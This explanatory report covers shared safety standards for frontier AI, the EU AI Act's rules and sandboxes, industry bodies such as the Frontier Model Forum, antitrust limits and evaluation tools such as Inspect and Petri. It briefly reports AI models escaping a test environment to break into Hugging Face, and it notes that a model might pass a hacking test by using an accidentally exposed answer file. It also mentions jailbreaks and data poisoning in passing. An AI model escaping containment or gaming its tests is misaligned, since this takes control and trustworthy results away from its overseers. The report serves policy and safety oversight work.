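# Shared safety standards for frontier AI and the role of regulatory sandboxes

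## What are shared standards and regulatory sandboxes, and whom does the EU AI Act bind?

Shared safety standards for frontier AI are common methods of testing, securing and documenting frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop or test an innovation for a limited time under an authority's supervision and guidance. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and limit the dangers of those models, and requires EU countries to set up sandboxes for AI.

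There is interest in common methods because several firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build models with much the same dangers, but no settled method exists for measuring those dangers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, lists the ones that firms have undertaken to assess in Europe: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Two firms may test for the same capability with different tasks, computing budgets and ideas of what counts as a dangerous result, so an outsider cannot tell whether a gap between their results comes from the models or from the tests. Developers also don't agree on how much protection is enough once a test has produced a worrying result.

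*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act still requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Authorities depend heavily on what the firms tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that campaign on AI policy. They object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. A common method would make that easier, because an authority could repeat a known test without first judging each firm's own design.

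### From company practice to harmonised standard

Shared rules differ in how formal they are and who writes them. The least formal begin as one company's own practice. Frontier developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is an example. A company can write and change its framework on its own, so the framework becomes a shared rule only if other firms copy it.

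Firms produce industry guidance together. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how developers evaluate and secure their models. Such guidance records best practices, which are ways of working that firms or experts recommend but that have no formal standing of their own.

A code of practice involves a public authority. The European Commission organised the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and independent experts wrote it. Firms sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

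International standards come from standards bodies with national members, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how management reviews the results. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can apply it, but it does not prescribe specific tests for frontier models.

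The most formal kind of shared standard in the EU is the harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write such standards. One of their drafts, prEN 18286, covers quality management at firms that make high-risk AI systems. A firm that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

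Formality and legal force do not always go together. ISO/IEC 42001 went through a full international procedure, yet it binds nobody until a contract or law refers to it. California's SB 53 gives legal force to the least formal kind of document, a developer's own safety framework. As Kodama and Chen explain, every large frontier developer must publish such a framework and can be fined up to one million dollars per violation for breaking it. Developers still decide most of what their frameworks commit them to.

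### Regulatory and technical sandboxes

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines an "AI regulatory sandbox" as a controlled framework, set up by a competent authority, in which providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under regulatory supervision. The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that describes the work's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements.

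A technical sandbox, unlike a regulatory one, is an isolated computing environment where software runs without access to outside systems. Developers test AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) in these environments so that a mistake or an attack does no harm elsewhere. News reports of agents escaping a "sandbox" refer to this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. The European Parliament's rapporteur Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

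A technical sandbox is a security measure that a firm can run without telling any authority. In a regulatory sandbox, the authority takes part from the planning stage. Isolation is optional there, because the definition in Article 3 allows tests in real-world conditions with actual users. A firm in a regulatory sandbox may well use a technical sandbox for part of its testing, but neither requires the other.

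### Models and systems

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems under different rules, and its definition of a regulatory sandbox mentions only systems. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. An AI system is a usable product or service built on one or more models. For example, a language model becomes part of an AI system when a firm adds a user interface and offers it to the public as a chatbot. Firms that build systems on a model, whether their own or someone else's, are "downstream providers".

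The rules for AI systems depend mainly on how the systems are used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next level covers high-risk systems, whose intended use brings them under the Act's strictest product requirements. Examples include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, scores exams, or decides whether someone gets a loan. Most other systems face light duties or none.

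The Act sorts general-purpose models by capability because classifying by use would not work for a frontier model. The same model may draft emails for one customer and write security software for another, and its developer cannot foresee every application. Some of the dangers that worry regulators, such as help with weapons, come from capabilities that the model has however it is used.

One firm can fall under both the rules for models and the rules for systems. OpenAI, for instance, develops models and also offers ChatGPT, a system built on them. The model rules apply even if a developer sells only the finished product. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds its model into its own system and makes that system available in the EU has also placed the model on the market. There is an exception for models used in purely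 internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Which developers the model rules reach

"General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is the Act's legal category for the most capable models. A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the law uses computing power as a stand-in. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, notes that the AI Office uses a figure a hundred times lower,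 10^23 operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

The threshold creates only a presumption that a model presents systemic risk. A provider can contest it by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that the model presents no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.

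A developer knows roughly how much compute a model uses before testing it, but compute is a poor measure of danger over time. Better training methods let smaller models match the abilities of older, larger ones, while growing training budgets push ordinary models past a fixed threshold. The legislators expected this, and recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the threshold. If it stays the same, the legal category will include more and more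 models that are not frontier models. California's SB 53 applies from 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure.

The EU AI Act binds providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are established inside or outside the Union (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It applies whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen point to Meta, which declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

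### The duties of model providers

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

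Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- Evaluation: the provider must test the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document the results, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- Risk mitigation: the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
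- Incident reporting: the provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Cybersecurity: the provider must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

These sentences set aims and leave the method open. Where the law says "without undue delay", the Code of Practice, in Kodama and Chen's summary, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. For evaluation, it recommends that testers have at least twenty business days with a model before release. A provider could satisfy the Act with other arrangements, but it would have to justify them to the Commission. A shared standard replaces a vague term in the law with a figure or a procedure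 that several firms can follow and an authority can check.

### The AI Office and the timetable

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its enforcement powers over providers of these models apply from 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. The Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose, order corrective measures, and impose fines.

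The Office used the first of these powers within the month. The lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including what the firms had changed in response.

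The Office also supervises some AI systems. Under Article 75(1), as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it alone supervises systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT would fall under this rule, while a national authority would supervise a recruitment tool that a separate start-up builds on an OpenAI model. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The Office also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

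The amendments allow the Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size of firm up. National authorities supervise most other systems, and many countries were slow to prepare. According to a European Parliament briefing, only eight countries had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

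The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems and the deadline for national sandboxes, but not the duties for models. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including the four duties for models with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each Member State to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others |
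| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the AI Office can already penalise a provider whose evaluations fall short, a year before every Member State must have a sandbox running. Frontier developers have therefore had to settle on their testing methods without waiting for lessons from the new sandboxes.

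## How do frontier developers agree on common safety practices?

Frontier developers have reached common safety practices mostly by copying one another. One company publishes a policy, competitors write their own versions, and an industry association then describes what the versions have in common. No authority has to approve the result. Frontier safety frameworks spread this way from 2023, and governments became involved after the first companies had written theirs.

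### From one company's policy to an industry practice

METR set out the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that month. In such a policy, the developer promises to have stronger safeguards ready before a model becomes capable enough to need them. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

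In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), attributes this kind of imitation partly to competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "race to the top" and thinks customers and the press sometimes produce it too. Amodei has an interest in this account, but it would help explain why firms adopted frameworks before any law required them.

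In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The pledge extended this practice beyond the firms that had started it, to Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

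By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted twelve major developers with published frameworks. All but Magic and NVIDIA were among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung also signed but are not on the Forum's list. The commitments contained no penalty for firms that failed to publish.

The Forum then turned to how companies put their frameworks into effect. Its list of *Publications* includes a technical report on capability assessments from April 2025, two from June on thresholds and on safeguards, and one from August on assessments by outsiders. A fifth report, on cyber risks, followed in February 2026. By then, California's SB 53 had made company frameworks a legal requirement, about two years after one firm began the practice.

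### What the frameworks share and where they differ

The frameworks have different names but mostly the same parts. The Forum lists five: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against those thresholds, mitigating risks, and governing the process.

Biological weapons illustrate how the parts fit together. A developer first identifies the danger, for instance that a model could help an untrained person produce a pathogen. It then defines a threshold, such as the point at which the model gives a novice significant help. Evaluators test new models to see whether they are close to that threshold. If a model is, the developer adds safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting the model's files from theft. Governance rules set out who in the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough and whether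 anyone outside checks that decision.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in 2025, found that the published frameworks share a similar structure. Their details differ much more, and the Forum acknowledges "significant variation" in how companies implement their frameworks. It wants companies to harmonise implementation so that outsiders can compare developers' assurances.

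Companies do not all track the same dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September. Firms that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks leave it out.

Developers also set thresholds differently. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. Google DeepMind defines separate "critical capability levels" for each danger. Meta's February 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards, and its strictest response applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one. A model that gives weapon-makers substantial help they could also find elsewhere might therefore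 trigger strict measures at one company and milder ones at another.

Developers also differ in how they respond to competitors. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledged the change. Such a clause makes a company's safeguards depend partly on what the least careful frontier developer does.

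### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it still had these six members. They did not include xAI or any European or Chinese developer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three criteria for membership. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It needs a track record of safety, which it demonstrates through documentation, review processes and research. It must also intend to contribute to the Forum's work. Each member has one seat on the board, and most directors run policy or governance at their companies.

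The Forum is small for its task. It had operating revenue of about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and spent between 55 and 61 per cent of its budget on programmes. It has to get much of its technical knowledge from its members' staff and outside experts. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million initiative supported by the Forum's four founding firms and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to twelve research projects in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in its second.

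Four workstreams carry out the Forum's work on best practices. They cover biological risks, cyber risks, the security of the models themselves, and safety frameworks. The biological workstream shows how a publication comes about. Every two months, the Forum brought together biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. These meetings fed into a series of short "issue briefs":

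- In December 2024, the Forum published a preliminary classification of biological safety tests, so that companies would at least use the same names for them.
- In March 2025, it proposed three tiers for reporting test results, with some information for the general public, some for trusted experts only, and some that companies keep private.
- In May 2025, it described what it called an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold, meaning the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

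The work moved from vocabulary to disclosure and then to the threshold. The longer technical reports on frameworks were produced through a similar process. Member firms, researchers and policymakers contribute, and the reports then undergo "careful review" before publication, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page. For cyber risks, experts also check that a text would not help attackers, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

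These publications record practices that leading firms already follow or are prepared to recommend. The practices are realistic because someone has usually tried them. But the firms they describe also fund the Forum and sit on its board, whereas in an international standards body, no single industry can approve a text alone.

### The information-sharing agreement

Developers can share safety practices more easily than safety failures. A company that finds a way around its own safeguards may want to keep quiet, because the news could help attackers or embarrass it with customers. But the same method may work on competitors' models, and competitors can only fix the weakness if they know about it.

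The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to deal with this problem. Before that, the Forum had tried out the idea on a small scale. When Anthropic was about to publish several "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and when OpenAI was publishing reports on misuse, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms. It then spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers settling the scope of a general arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

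| Category | Examples of what firms may share |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways to bypass safeguards |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities relevant to weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous operation |

Only member firms take part in the agreement, and sharing is voluntary, so a company that discovers a weakness can keep it to itself. The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, which leaves out most ordinary product faults. Legal protections apply to the exchange.

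In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that a student and an attacker might both ask. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

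The update gives no count of the reports firms exchanged and no example of a company fixing a weakness because of a competitor's warning. Outsiders can conclude from it that the channel works and that members use it, but not how often they use it or how much harm it has prevented. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public list of jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum could still publish totals, or the average time between a warning and a fix, without revealing anything useful to them.

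Voluntary sharing also differs from incident reporting, where a law or contract obliges a company to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might informally warn a government about a new capability or an early test result, and called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage such warnings. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but a jailbreak that a company discovers in its own laboratory may never cause one.

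### The case for industry leadership

Developers have knowledge that authorities lack, because their staff train the models, see unusual behaviour first and know which safeguards fail in practice. They can also change a test within weeks if a new attack makes it useless, so common practices can adapt faster than laws or formal standards, which usually take years.

*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported on 2 September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing in Europe for fast-moving industry practices, which firms would develop alongside government oversight. The companies said these practices could deal with cybersecurity risks and avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". They made this case as governments were examining the summer's hacking incidents.

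Two developers may each prefer to test a model for another month but know that the other could use that month to win customers. Both may then release early, although both would have accepted a common rule to wait. A shared standard removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting, so it can work without either firm becoming more conscientious.

Ten days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) took the argument further by calling for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. It proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators to their daily work, developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The second step combines two different measures, "common safety standards" and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

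The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes what the second step might involve. Developers could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass certain safety checks before further development or release. They could also limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

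Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. If he is right, the problem of two firms both releasing early is much less serious than Amodei believes, and much of the case for common rules no longer holds.

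OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the idea came from Hassabis. Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States.

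In June, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three favoured independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. By setting up a standards body themselves, the companies can begin before that disagreement is settled.

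### Objections to industry leadership

Companies that need one another's consent tend to adopt rules that all of them can already meet. A developer with weak security has little reason to approve a standard that its own data centres would fail. The Forum's method carries this risk because it starts from existing practice and looks for consensus. A report on what leading firms have in common will tend to leave out the strictest measure if only one firm takes it. The information-sharing agreement is a partial counterexample, because members had to create a channel that none of them had before, but they don't have to share anything through it.

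If only a small group of established firms sets the standards, they could write rules that cost them little and newcomers a lot. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) described Amodei's proposal as a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a constraint that Anthropic imposes on itself becomes an advantage once the state extends it to everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that only wealthy companies could meet heavy requirements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

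These two objections, that the rules will be too weak and that they will be too heavy, could both be true of the same standard. Requiring long documentation and a large compliance department would hardly trouble Google, but it could keep a start-up out of the market and might do little to prevent an accident. Much depends on what the rule requires. A duty to protect a model's files from theft also costs money, but it addresses a real danger whoever owns the model.

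The Forum's membership criteria partly justify the criticism of it. A new developer cannot easily show a track record of safety, and existing members have an interest in who joins them. But a group that exchanges jailbreaks has to be somewhat selective, because an unreliable participant could leak them. The objection would be weaker if the Forum carries out its plan to include non-members in information sharing. The plan would do less to address the objection as it applies to best practices, because non-members would still have no seat on the board.

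Enforcement is the most serious weakness. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, is an example. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short of what a model's capabilities required. Anthropic replaced them with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

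Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stops development alone may leave the world less safe, because the firms with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take by itself from those it recommends to the whole industry. It also introduces regular risk reports and a public roadmap for safety work.

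The revision supports the objection, because Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise when competition made it hard to keep, and it needed no one else's consent. California's SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. But Anthropic's reasons also support common rules. If a promise fails because competitors have not made the same one, a rule that binds all of them could succeed. The episode is evidence against relying on separate promises that each company can withdraw.

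Voluntary testing has faced the same difficulty. Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and the Institute had no power to require it to do so. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* describes the decision as a first for a major model.

A body like FINRA could in principle do better, but it depends on legal backing that developers cannot create by themselves. US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join such an organisation, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can therefore fine a broker or expel it from the industry. A frontier developer that left a purely private standards authority would lose some reputation but could keep training models.

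Amodei has moved towards this view. His first essay described regulation of all US frontier companies as the most effective method of pacing, because it would cover firms that were unwilling to cooperate. By November he was proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic pledged to start following some of these principles voluntarily. Industry practice would then serve as a trial version of the law rather than a substitute for it.

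### When competitors may lawfully agree

Frontier developers compete with one another, so competition law limits what they may agree on. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between Member States. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for an infringement.

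An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable to achieving these benefits, and it must not allow the companies to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies must assess for themselves whether they meet these conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

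Standards receive relatively favourable treatment because they often help competition. When products work together, or when buyers can compare them on the same measure, new suppliers find it easier to enter a market. Under the Commission's guidelines of 2023 on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard will normally not restrict competition if:

- all competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard;
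- the procedure for adopting it is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with it;
- anyone can obtain access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agreement that misses one of these conditions is not automatically unlawful, but the companies then have to examine its actual effects, including their market share and whether rivals can use other standards. The Forum's public reports do well on access and freedom to comply, since anyone can read them and nobody has to follow them. The Forum is weaker on participation because, although outside experts join its working groups, non-member developers have no part in its decisions.

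Three developers might, for example, agree on how to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would use the same tasks, give their models the same amount of computing power and report the results in the same form. Each company would still decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge, so they would continue to compete. Customers could also compare their products more easily. Such a test method fits well within the Commission's conditions if other developers can use it and help design it.

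Now suppose the same three developers agree not to train a larger model before the following summer. Each gives up an important way of competing with the others, and customers wait longer for better products. This comes close to the treaty's own example of limiting technical development. A safety motive alone does not take the agreement outside Article 101. Under Article 101(3), the developers would have to show that the delay brought benefits, that consumers shared them, and that no milder measure, such as better tests or more safeguards, would achieve them.

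Huijts, a competition lawyer, similarly distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents. He concludes that carefully structured discussions on common safety standards may be possible as long as they do not hinder other firms from entering the market or expanding. He also suggests that such discussions might fill a gap in the AI Act, which he reads as generally not covering internal research models or pre-market testing.

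Common thresholds fall between these cases. If the companies agree that no model may exceed a threshold without certain safeguards, the threshold determines what reaches customers and when, even though it looks like part of a test. aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a firm that helps set a threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model clears it. The risk is smaller if the companies agree only on how to measure the capability and each decides separately how to respond, or if independent experts choose the threshold based on published evidence.

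Information sharing requires similar care. A warning that a certain prompt defeats several companies' safeguards reveals little about any firm's commercial plans, but news that a competitor's next model will be ready in March, or that a training run has failed, could help companies align their behaviour without a formal agreement. The narrow categories in the Forum's agreement therefore serve a legal purpose as well as a practical one. The Forum reports that its procedures protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

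US law makes a comparable distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal *per se*, without weighing its benefits. They judge most genuine collaborations under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits with the harm to competition. Holland & Knight explain that a court would view a joint promise to slow development very differently from joint investment in safety research by firms that set their own timetables. Existing statutes on joint research offer only partial protection.

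Companies have had little official guidance on which kinds of cooperation antitrust law allows. The US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral, had not replaced them by July 2026. A writer in Lawfare argues that such uncertainty discourages even harmless cooperation, and proposes that the authorities promise to assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also describes concern inside AI companies that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny. A later Lawfare article treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case because it may be the most valuable form of cooperation for safety but is also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

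Officials reacted cautiously to the September proposals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted antitrust exemptions while they lobbied for new rules, and warned of "moat digging". Another senior US official said at an event on 17 September that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). The article's headline indicates that the EU's competition chief saw competition itself as a protection. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development.

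On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the United States, according to OpEdNews' *Big AI*, an opinion article. They alleged that the companies had colluded to slow AI development. Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) also covered the case. The claim may be hard to prove, because public support for a slower pace is weaker evidence of collusion than a signed commitment with dates and limits would be. Still, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep even discussions of safety narrow.

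Under the Commission's conditions, an industry-led standard is legally safest when compliance is voluntary, but the objection to voluntary frameworks is that companies can abandon them. Article 101 applies to conduct that companies choose for themselves, so developers do not infringe it by obeying a law that leaves them no choice. A parliament could therefore require every developer to meet a threshold or limit its pace of development, whereas developers who agreed to this by contract would risk infringing Article 101.

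## Which safety tools and tests are shared?

Competing developers can share test methods with less legal risk than any other part of their safety work, and much of this sharing happens through software. Evaluators who follow a written guideline must still choose the tasks, the scoring and what to record, while a shared tool comes with most of these already set. Two evaluators who run the same tool with the same settings can compare their results, even if no standards body has approved the method.

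The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began using this approach in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers can submit a model, and NIST tests it on datasets they cannot see, using the same metrics and scoring for every model. Each developer then learns how its model compares with the others. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet measure the main dangers of frontier models.

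### How Inspect works

Inspect is an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops it with Meridian Labs. An evaluation in Inspect has four main parts:

- The task defines the evaluation as a whole and draws on a dataset of problems, often with their correct answers.
- The solver controls how the model works on each problem, including the prompt and any tools it may use.
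- The scorer grades the result, either by a fixed rule or by asking another model to judge it.
- The log records what happened, so that people can inspect the run afterwards.

In a hacking test, for example, the dataset might contain descriptions of vulnerable computers, each with a string of text hidden on it. The solver gives the model a command line and lets it work until it submits an answer or reaches a set limit. The scorer checks whether the answer matches the hidden string. The log records each command, so a reader can see whether the model broke into the computer or found the answer in a file that the test's designers had accidentally left accessible. An evaluator can also apply a different scoring rule to the old log without running the model again.

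The UK AISI's *Inspect* guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations that can run on any model. In early 2026, METR moved its own tests of software skills to Inspect from a framework it had built itself. Public institutes also recommend Inspect. Their international network, NAAIMES, published its first guidance for independent evaluators in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as software with many public tests installed.

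Inspect leaves many choices to its users. One user may allow a model a single attempt while another allows ten, and each can write a new scorer. Their scores will then differ even though both used Inspect, but they should be able to find the cause in the logs.

### Auditing agents and hidden benchmarks

A fixed list of questions works poorly for behaviour that appears only in long, unusual conversations, so Anthropic built an auditing agent, a model that tests another model by playing the user and inventing a scenario. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model will help a financial adviser cheat a client". The agent makes up the firm, the files and the dialogue, and a second model scores the transcript for traits such as flattery, deception or willingness to help with crimes. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that runs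 on Inspect.

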